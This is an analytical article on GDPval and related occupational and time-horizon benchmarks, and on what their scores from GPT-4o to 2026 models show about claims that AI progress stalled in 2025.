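# GDPval and other occupational task evaluations as evidence of AI progress in 2025

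## The claim that AI had stalled in 2025, and tests built from paid work

An occupational task evaluation tests an AI model on work from a real job, using that job's standards. GDPval, which OpenAI published on 25 September 2025, is one example. Professionals from 44 occupations compare reports, spreadsheets and other finished work by AI models with experienced colleagues' work on the same tasks. The name comes from gross domestic product, because OpenAI chose the occupations from the industries that contribute most to it.

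GDPval appeared seven weeks after the release of GPT-5, while commentators were arguing over whether AI had stopped improving. People soon cited its scores as evidence against the claim that it had. The strength of this evidence depends on what "stopped improving" means, and the commentators did not all mean the same thing by it.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman likened GPT-3 to a high school student and said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

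Two days later, in the essay *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025), the cognitive scientist and long-time industry critic Gary Marcus called the model "just the latest incremental advance". Users had posted lists of its errors within hours of the release. It still broke the rules of chess and made mistakes when asked about the parts of objects in pictures. About 3,000 people had successfully petitioned to get an older model back. On Polymarket, a prediction market, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his own first queries correctly.

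Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes for *The New Yorker*, offered an explanation for the claimed stall in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Developers got much better models by making them bigger and training them on more text. By his account, this approach brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, so from about autumn 2024 companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In a radio interview, NSPR's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he said that after GPT-4 progress "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

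The interviewer also mentioned to Newport that an MIT report had led to headlines that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, that Altman had floated the idea of an AI bubble, and that technology stocks had dipped. Newport called it "almost a crisis moment for AI companies", because they needed hugely lucrative products to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. One of the more sensational headlines was Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, in the magazine Futurism.

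These pieces are less independent than their number suggests, and much of the expert case for a plateau came from a small group of people. Newport quoted Marcus, and Wilkins reported what Marcus had told *The New Yorker*. Marcus's *OpenAI's Waterloo?* then cited Futurism and *The New Yorker* as signs that the press had come round to his view. The petition and the betting market are separate evidence that GPT-5 disappointed people.

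### Three things "stalled" could mean

The claim that AI had stalled could mean **smaller gains on tests**. Marcus made it in this sense when he wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month before, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But rival models released a month apart usually score close together, even when the field is moving fast. Newport compared GPT-5's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI, when it published GDPval, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, its model of spring 2024. GPT-5 could be only slightly better than Grok 4, a smaller advance than GPT-4 was, and still much better than GPT-4o.

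Another version of the complaint is that the gains do not matter because **users do not notice them**. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies calling the 2025 models "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models", although the newer ones did better on benchmarks. The evidence for this complaint in August 2025 was thin. Marcus was reporting an impression. The petition, which Newport said had more than 4,000 signatures, shows which chatbot some people preferred to talk to, and that may have little to do with which model builds a better spreadsheet.

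Talk of a bubble concerned a different claim, that AI had brought **no gain in economic value**. The main evidence was the 95% failure rate, but a rate measured at one date can't show a stall by itself. That would take the same count for 2024 and no improvement since. Newport's explanation for the failures, that models hallucinate and become unreliable outside narrow uses, also describes how good the models were, not how fast they were improving.

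Marcus used the phrase "hit a wall" to mean that AI kept making the same kinds of errors in chess, vision, and sometimes counting: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." An average score can rise for years while such errors persist, so a rising average does not refute his claim.

An occupational test bears most directly on smaller gains on tests, because it is itself a test, and one that stays closer to paid work than most. It also gives some purchase on Newport's causal story. If post-training only polishes particular skills, scores should move less on a test spread over 44 occupations than on coding problems. (A company can of course aim its post-training at office work too.)

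GDPval provides partial evidence on whether users notice the gains in newer models. Its graders work in the occupation being tested and do not know which deliverable was made by AI. If they prefer a newer model's work, people with relevant experience can see a difference. But unlike users, graders receive a finished file and never have to write the request, fix the result or answer for it to a client.

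GDPval can settle very little about economic value, and it was not designed to. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, offer it as an alternative to adoption rates, usage patterns and AI's contribution to GDP growth. They call those measures lagging indicators because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a direct measure of what models can do should give earlier evidence. This seems right, but if value arrives so long after capability, a high GDPval score is weak evidence that economic gains would soon follow, just as failed pilots in 2025 are weak evidence that the models had stalled.

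### From exam questions to freelance jobs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so a developer can use it to compare this year's model with last year's or with a rival's. For years, many standard benchmarks resembled school exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of questions in dozens of subjects.

Such tests are a poor guide to work for several reasons, three of which appear in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Benchmark tasks are often artificial, with no economic value of their own. Test makers also tend to pick tasks that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, screened out questions that the best models of the day could answer. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen,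 so they exaggerate how far models trail people, and later gains are measured from an artificially low starting point. Finally, models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than they did the last, after which the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one.

Tasks that a program can mark can also flatter the models, because developers can train on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. Any task that a program can mark can therefore become training material, as a main author on the METR paper observed in a post from METR (2026). To avoid flattering the models, a test maker would have to build more realistic exercises than the laboratories do, "which is hard".

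Evidence from November 2026 fits this worry. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities kept growing exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

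*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a similar account of how OpenAI came to GDPval. The company concedes that academic tests and coding contests often fall short of what people do in their everyday work. It says MMLU came first, followed by SWE-Bench, which consists of software bugs to fix, and by tests of machine learning engineering and of work with research papers. After those came SWE-Lancer, which it calls "market-based", and finally GDPval. This is a neat account by OpenAI of its own product, and the company had an obvious interest in showing progress that autumn. Still, GDPval can hardly have begun as an answer to the August critics. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues had each one reviewed about five times, which is too much work for seven weeks.

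SWE-Lancer is the real forerunner of GDPval. Three of its four authors, Samuel Miserendino, Michele Wang and Tejal Patwardhan, went on to work on the later benchmark. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers collected over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. The price a client paid set the value of each job, whereas in most benchmarks the author of a question decides what it is worth.

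The jobs are either independent engineering tasks or managerial ones. In the engineering tasks, which range from minor bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000, the model writes the code itself, and the researchers run the finished program through tests that experienced engineers have checked three times. In the managerial tasks, the model chooses among competing technical proposals and passes if it picks the one the original hiring manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, passed 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones. It would have earned about $403,000 at the clients' prices.

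That sum is a doubtful measure of difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, so a model that earns twice as much has not necessarily learned to do harder work. This is surprising, because price should rise with the hours a job takes, and longer jobs should be harder. The METR post cited above, whose author had expected a correlation, says "I still don't know why this is."

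SWE-Lancer also covers a single trade. GDPval extends the idea to lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks. It uses human experts instead of an automatic check, because no program can test whether a legal brief works. This makes GDPval much harder to turn into training material than an exam with an answer key, and much more expensive to run.

### METR's time horizon

The other measure that figured in the debate was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model several times on the same tasks, with a program marking each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve:

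p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

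A model's time horizon describes how hard the tasks it can complete are, measured by how long they take a person. People often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended, but METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

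GPT-5's horizon was only about a quarter longer than o3's, but the measurement is too coarse for that small gain to support the critics. METR puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, somewhat less when comparing models with each other, and a METR author sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The estimates also depend on few tasks at any given time. Progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in that range. Most of the longer tasks have only estimates of how long they take humans, not measured times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up that year.

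The trend over several years is more reliable, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. But a tenfold gain in horizon is easier at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The models of 2025 were already past this easier range, so the correction does not reduce that year's gains.

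How far METR's chart applies to ordinary work is disputed. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees about the rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its models could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. His data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual work.

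The METR post also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight, so a trend in software may not hold in other fields. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser therefore had reason to put GDPval, which covers many other trades, next to METR's chart when he answered the stall claim in the autumn of 2025. But METR's tasks are self-contained and GDPval's prompts supply the full context, whereas in most jobs, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, it takes effort to work out what the task is. Agreement between the two measures is not evidence about that part of the work.

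## How GDPval was built and graded

To decide which jobs to test, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI first used US industry figures for the second quarter of 2024 to select the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of GDP. Together, these sectors produce about three-quarters of GDP.

Next they assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers, and ranked the occupations in each sector by total pay (roughly the number of workers times the average salary). From each sector they took the five highest-ranked occupations that passed a test for being "predominantly digital". Retail trade supplied only four, presumably because no fifth occupation passed, so the total is 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, but the occupations differ enormously in size.

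| Sector | Share of GDP | Largest chosen occupation, by total pay | Smallest chosen occupation, by total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property and community association managers, $24.5bn | Concierges, $1.8bn |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $33.8bn | Recreation workers, $11.5bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | First-line supervisors of production workers, $51.1bn | Mechanical engineers, $31.6bn |
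| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2bn | Project management specialists, $108.8bn |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323.1bn | Medical secretaries, $37.9bn |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers, $147.7bn | Financial and investment analysts, $39.7bn |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477.2bn | Private detectives, $2.4bn |
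| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Non-technical sales representatives, $103.2bn | Order clerks, $3.9bn |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, $16.6bn | Film and video editors, $2.4bn |

OpenAI nevertheless gave every occupation five tasks in the gold subset, so concierges count as much in the published scores as general and operations managers, whose combined earnings are more than 250 times as large. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 220 tasks to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, and weighted the tasks by each sector's GDP and each occupation's employment. This raised the combined weight of the 15 sales and management occupations from 34% to 40%, a modest change at least for these large groups.

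### The digital test

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks that make up each job, with survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each one is. Patwardhan and colleagues gave every task to GPT-4o and told it to return 1 for primarily "digital/knowledge work" and 0 for primarily manual or physical work. An occupation's digital score is a weighted average of these labels:

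D = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is GPT-4o's label for task i, and wᵢ is the task's share of the occupation's total rating. A task's rating is the plain average of the three survey ratings, each divided by its maximum. The cut-off for D was 0.6.

Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified for GDPval, with a score of 0.64 against a threshold of 0.6. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled ten of these as digital, including answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise. It labelled greeting customers as manual. If GPT-4o had labelled any one of the ten as manual, the occupation would have fallen below the threshold and been excluded.

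GPT-4o had only two answers to choose from, so a conversation across a shop counter can count as digital. Registered nurses score 0.81 this way, and first-line supervisors of police and detectives 0.76. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their scores against an established classification by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and found that occupations with higher digital scores involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. The label therefore separates mental from manual work, but the check does not show whether the mental work happens at a computer.

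The labels for particular jobs may also be unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues broadly followed a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to estimate which O*NET tasks AI could affect. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated that exercise with three frontier models, the models' answers differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. GDPval includes five kinds of first-line supervisor, and OpenAI used only GPT-4o for its labels. The two exercises asked the models different questions, so the finding may not fully apply to GDPval. Labeling errors would change which jobs are in the test, but not how well a model does in any of them.

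### Writing and reviewing the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct approaches, and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years' experience on average, lived mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and earned at least $40 an hour regardless of how well the models did. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the National Park Service. GDPval therefore compares models with established professionals, who are probably better than the typical worker in the same job.

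Each GDPval task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable an expert made to fulfil it. The experts drew on their own past work. Some deliverables were existing work products, and the experts made others in the same style. They replaced any private or confidential details with fictional ones.

An OpenAI model screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a task that would take five minutes, though the experts could overrule it. Three stages of human review followed. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements. Then someone from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A final reviewer revised the task with the writer until it was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and about five on average.

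Experts in each occupation also rated the tasks, and the gold subset averaged 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness and 3.3 for difficulty. The representativeness score is encouraging but easy to read too much into, because the reviewers came mainly from the same pool as the task writers, and a task can closely resemble real work in an occupation even if workers spend little time on it.

Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster reproduces a GDPval task from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club sells a secondary membership, the "hale club", that lets members and prospective members live on the property before or while they buy or build a home there. Concierges handle the reservations. The expert explains this in the request and asks for a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that covers every step of a reservation with screenshots. It has to be easy to follow, "professionally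 branded" and suitable for print and screen, because the whole concierge team will use it as the official reference. The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

Someone has already done the part of this job that would be hardest for an outsider, which was to learn how the reservation software behaves, take the screenshots, and decide that the team needed a written procedure. The remaining work is to put the steps in order, match them to the pictures, and lay out a document that looks professional. This is still real office work, and a bad layout would spoil it, so it is reasonable that graders care about appearance. Other tasks require more analysis. For example, one accounting task, which Zeinali and colleagues use as an illustration, is to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour.

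### The blind comparison

OpenAI recruited other professionals from the same occupations to grade the deliverables. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables, one by the human expert and at least one by a model. The grader ranked the deliverables by how well they fulfilled the request and wrote a justification. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took more than an hour on average.

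Graders can weigh structure, style and appearance along with correctness. OpenAI also had experts write rubrics for the tasks, but in the paper these guide the automated grader, an AI model trained to imitate human graders' verdicts. Human graders produced the scores OpenAI published in September 2025.

For those scores, OpenAI ran each model three times on every prompt and had three graders judge each result. This makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the gold subset. Each comparison takes over an hour, so testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time, which probably explains why OpenAI graded 220 tasks and not all 1,320. The three runs reduce the effect of luck, and the three graders reduce the effect of individual taste, which matters because two graders agree only about 71% of the time. But all nine comparisons use the same human deliverable,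 so if the expert did a poor job on a task, every model benefits in all nine.

The comparison is also less blind than OpenAI's announcement suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames but did not change the content or style, and they acknowledge that graders may have been able to guess which model they were grading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

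Graders who recognise the model's work might mark it down out of loyalty to their profession or mark it up out of surprise at its quality, so it is hard to know which way this biases the scores. In either case, the scores would partly reflect attitudes to AI. A bigger problem for measuring progress is that the effect could change between model generations, if newer models write less recognisably or graders get better at spotting them. Rewriting every deliverable in a neutral style would not fix this, because style is part of what graders judge. Asking graders afterwards to guess which deliverable was the model's would at least show how often they can tell.

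### Why 50% is not parity

Each comparison ends in one of three verdicts: the model's deliverable is better than the expert's, as good as it, or worse. The headline figure is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons

The model's win-or-tie rate equals one minus the share of comparisons that the human expert wins outright, so a rising rate means that graders prefer the expert's work less often.

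It is tempting to read 50% as the point at which model and expert are equally good, and Patwardhan and colleagues do so on their poster, where they call it the "50% parity line". But ties count in favour of both sides. Suppose two equally good workers tie in a fraction t of their comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If two equally good competitors tie in 15% of comparisons, each wins 42.5% and has a win-or-tie rate of 57.5%. With the same share of ties, a model with a 50% win-or-tie rate against an expert wins 35% of comparisons and loses 50%. The expert's win-or-tie rate is 65%, so the model is clearly behind even though it has reached the supposed parity line of 50%.

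Counting only wins creates the opposite error. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, shows this plain win rate by default on its GDPval page, and the two equal workers would score only 42.5% on it. Counting each tie as half a win would put parity at 50% however many ties there were. Patwardhan and colleagues give ties half credit when they calculate how often graders agree, but not in the headline rate. The choice has little effect on how fast models seem to improve, provided the share of ties stays about the same, but it matters more for the claim that they have caught up with people.

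GDPval also grades a model's work only relative to a human's, so the score depends on how good the human's work is, and a win or loss doesn't show whether a client would accept the model's work. Zeinali and colleagues collected two new sets of human deliverables for the same tasks, one from experts working alone and one from experts using Claude. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as the unassisted ones. An AI model judged these comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is large. Zeinali and colleagues consider the assisted expert closer to how many professionals work.

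Patwardhan and colleagues say the win rate has "no upper limit" because they could replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. That would keep the test useful, but scores against different baselines would not be comparable. The win rate against the original human deliverables cannot exceed 100%.

### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues write in their abstract that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET's work activities for its 44 occupations. The gold subset covers 26 of the 41 activities, or 63%, but these are very broad categories, such as thinking creatively and analysing data. The subset covers 208 of O*NET's 1,470 specific tasks for these occupations, or 14%, which averages about five out of 33 tasks per occupation.

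The sample is small, and it also leans heavily towards work that produces a file. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work, along with tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. For some jobs these exclusions remove most of the work. GPT-4o labelled 36% of counter and rental clerks' work as manual. On a rough count, another 39% consists of taking orders, explaining fees, answering the telephone and advising customers, which GDPval can test only in writing because it involves no customers. That leaves about a quarter of the job, such as working out charges and keeping records of rentals. For nurses, one of OpenAI's example deliverables is a care plan, and a model that wins on such tasks has shown only that it can write good care plans.

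*AI Exposure Scores* raises a further objection to every method that breaks jobs into tasks. A list of tasks "cannot capture the connective tissue between items", and the judgment, trust and relationships that matter in a workplace are impossible to score outside it. Eloundou and colleagues conceded in 2023 that their analysis would largely fail if most work in an occupation does not divide into tasks. I expect this to affect GDPval less because its claims are narrower. A model that gets better at written deliverables has improved, whatever share of a job those deliverables make up. The objection applies much more strongly to reading a win-or-tie rate for lawyers as the share of lawyers' work that AI can do.

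Another limit is that the tasks are one-shot, so a model gets a single prompt with everything in it and submits a single answer. It cannot ask the golf club's manager a question or get comments on a draft. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who would have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief was the right way to help.

Patwardhan and colleagues had graders rate the instructions, and the graders judged 89% of the gold tasks well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as such instructions are in real work. So the prompts do not seem unusually clear or detailed for written requests. But a lot of work does not start with a written request, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts and left it to find out more for itself.

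### How long the tasks take

Patwardhan and colleagues write that the tasks take an expert 7 hours on average. For the gold subset, they report a median of 5 hours and a mean of 9.5, while their analysis of time savings uses an average of 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours. The 7 hours may be this figure rounded up, but they do not explain why it differs from 9.5. The median is the best guide to a typical task because a few very long tasks pull up the mean. A quarter of the gold tasks take 2.4 hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

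These times are self-reported. The expert who wrote each task stated how long the work takes in real life, and other reviewers from the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. People can misjudge such times in either direction, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. The reported time may also include work already completed in the prompt. If the golf-club concierge counted the hours spent collecting the screenshots, the task given to the model is shorter than the reported time. A five-hour task in GDPval is therefore not necessarily as long as a five-hour task in METR's set, and GDPval scores cannot be converted into a time horizon.

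The dollar values have the same weakness because OpenAI calculated them by multiplying each task's reported hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. The median gold task is valued at $175 and the average is $398. SWE-Lancer avoided the problem by using prices that clients had actually paid.

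## GDPval scores from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

In September 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues published expert judgments of seven models, four from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI has since reported scores for several of its newer models and a few from its rivals. The table gives each model's win-or-tie rate against the human experts.

| Model | Release | Win-or-tie rate |
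|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% (38.8% in later tables) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% |
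| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |

The scores from December 2025 onwards come from three OpenAI launch announcements: *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Each model has a slower, more expensive "Pro" version, which scored higher than the standard version for GPT‑5.2 and slightly lower for GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5.

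OpenAI says "expert human judges" graded GPT-5.2. It did not say who graded the models in its April 2026 table, so expert grading is an assumption for GPT-5.4 and later models. The assumption is reasonable because the measure has the same name and OpenAI lists the scores side by side.

The series then stops. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of the next model, gives only ratings from GDPval-AA, a rerun graded by AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has no GDPval row. OpenAI gave no reason in either announcement. The cost of expert grading may have played a part, and the test had little room left to separate the best model from the next one, since the best model already won or tied 85% of the time. Neither announcement includes a score against the stronger baselines that Patwardhan and colleagues had proposed for that situation.

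### Doubled or tripled

The early win rates reported by Patwardhan and colleagues very probably include ties, although their cost analysis defines a win rate as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the expert's. They report 39.0% for GPT-5, which is close to the 38.8% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI published in December. OpenAI put GPT-5's outright wins at only 35.5%.

GPT-4o's score is less certain. The paper gives 12.5% for wins and ties combined, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, gives 13.7%.

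This matters for how OpenAI described the rise. In the text of its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that performance had "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In a chart caption on the same page it wrote "more than tripled in a year". GPT-5's 39.0% is 3.1 times 12.5% and 2.8 times 13.7%, so the caption is right only with the paper's figure, while "more than doubled" is true with either. (The year was also fifteen months long.)

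### Three dates and two curves

Patwardhan and colleagues write that OpenAI's models improved "roughly linearly over time", and OpenAI's announcement calls it "a clear linear trend". Very little data supports this trend, because OpenAI tested four of its own models and had released two of them, o4-mini and o3, on the same day, so the scores cover only three release dates.

Whether progress on GDPval slowed during 2025 depends on which model represents April 2025. With o3, the score rose 22.7 points in the 11 months after GPT-4o, about 2 points a month, then 3.8 points in the just under four months to GPT-5, about 1 point a month. With o4-mini, progress sped up, from 1.5 points a month to 2.7. o3 is the better choice because it is the stronger model, so the data suggest that scores were levelling off, but only weakly.

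A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 climbs 1.8 points a month and passes through 32.4% in April 2025. o3 scored 2.8 points above that, which is not much given the sampling error in these scores. A curve that flattens out also fits:

p(t) = L − (L − 12.5) · e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of months since GPT-4o's release, L is the ceiling the score approaches, and k sets how fast it approaches. With L at 48.7% and k at 0.089, the curve passes exactly through all three scores. This fit is not evidence for the curve, because the curve has enough adjustable numbers to pass through almost any three rising scores whose growth slows. The ceiling is also very sensitive to small errors. If o3's score were lower by 1.2 points, the gap between the two published figures for GPT-4o, the ceiling would rise from 49% to about 65%.

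For December 2025, the line predicts 46% and the curve 42%. So in September the three scores supported OpenAI's description and a critic's about equally well, and one more release was unlikely to show which was better unless its score was far from both predictions.

### Schrittwieser's argument

Two days after GDPval came out, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, addressed the objection that progress was levelling off in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (27 September 2025). He began with METR's time horizon for software tasks, where the models of summer 2025 were on or above the long-run trend. Because software might be a special case, he then turned to GDPval, which showed a similar rise over a much wider range of work.

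He acknowledged that OpenAI's chart seemed to flatten at GPT-5, and attributed this mostly to GPT-5 being aimed at consumers. His main counterexample was Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released two days before GPT-5. It scored 47.6%, nearly nine points more than GPT-5.

The scores support his view. From o3 to Opus 4.1, the best score rose 12.4 points in under four months, or 3.4 points a month, up from 2 points a month before that. OpenAI's scores flattened while the best score from any company kept rising.

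The argument's weak point is that OpenAI tested no Anthropic model from 2024. Opus 4.1 did best on formatted files such as slides and spreadsheets. If Anthropic's models had always been better at this work, a series that starts with GPT-4o and ends with Opus 4.1 makes an older lead look like recent progress. If an Anthropic model of May 2024 would have scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, the best score rose by 1.7 points a month up to August 2025, not 2.4. Scores would still have been rising, but no faster than those of OpenAI's own models. Schrittwieser also worked for Anthropic, though he had little choice but to use Opus 4.1 because it had the top score.

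His claim that GDPval extends the software trend has mixed support. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, as METR's method assumes. But the results varied by sector. The strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model scored low in some other sectors. The average can therefore rise with the software trend even if some sectors don't follow it.

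### The jump to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 did land far from both curves. It scored 70.9%, 32 points above GPT-5 four months earlier, or nearly 8 points a month. OpenAI's straight line would not have reached that score until about January 2027.

The Decoder's article *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* made the jump look faster still. It described a rise of over 80% "in just a month", presumably because GPT-5.1 had come out four weeks earlier. But OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-5.1. It filled the GPT-5.1 column with GPT-5's score from August and put "GPT-5" in brackets.

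Starting from GPT-5 also makes progress look faster. From Opus 4.1, the best model in August, to GPT-5.2, the rise was 23 points, or about 5.5 a month. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 with tools that GPT-5 did not have, so the gain is not due to the model alone.

The more interesting complication is ties. OpenAI published three versions of the result:

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
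| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Outright wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

Graders called a tie in 3.3% of GPT-5's comparisons and 21.1% of GPT-5.2's. Of the 32-point rise in the headline rate, about 14 points are wins and 18 are ties. Some growth in ties is natural, because a model that used to lose narrowly should start to tie as it improves. But GPT-5 already won more than a third of its comparisons, so it seems odd that graders almost never rated its work equal to the expert's. Perhaps the instructions to graders changed between the two rounds, or different graders took part. OpenAI did not comment on the difference in tie rates.

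OpenAI also did not explain the "no ties" row, whose figures are close to what one gets by counting each tie as half a win. If that is what they measure, parity is 50%, and GPT-5.2's 61.0% is well above that. Graders also preferred the model's deliverable in 49.8% of comparisons and the expert's in 29.1%. So OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 "performs at or above a human expert level" on these tasks does not depend on treating a 50% win-or-tie rate as parity.

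The pace of improvement depends on the measure. The headline rate rose 7.8 points a month, the "no ties" score 5.8, and the outright win rate 3.5.

Some of the ties may later have turned into wins. In The Decoder's article on the next model, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*, the caption to OpenAI's chart gives GPT-5.4 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties. These add up to 140%, so at least one is wrong. If 70.8% is the share of wins, which is consistent with a headline rate of 83.0%, outright wins rose 21 points between December and March while the headline rate rose 12. The headline rate alone could well understate the improvement, though the garbled caption is weak evidence for this.

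### How the forecasts turned out

Schrittwieser ended his essay with three forecasts, which he called a fairly conservative extrapolation. Models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

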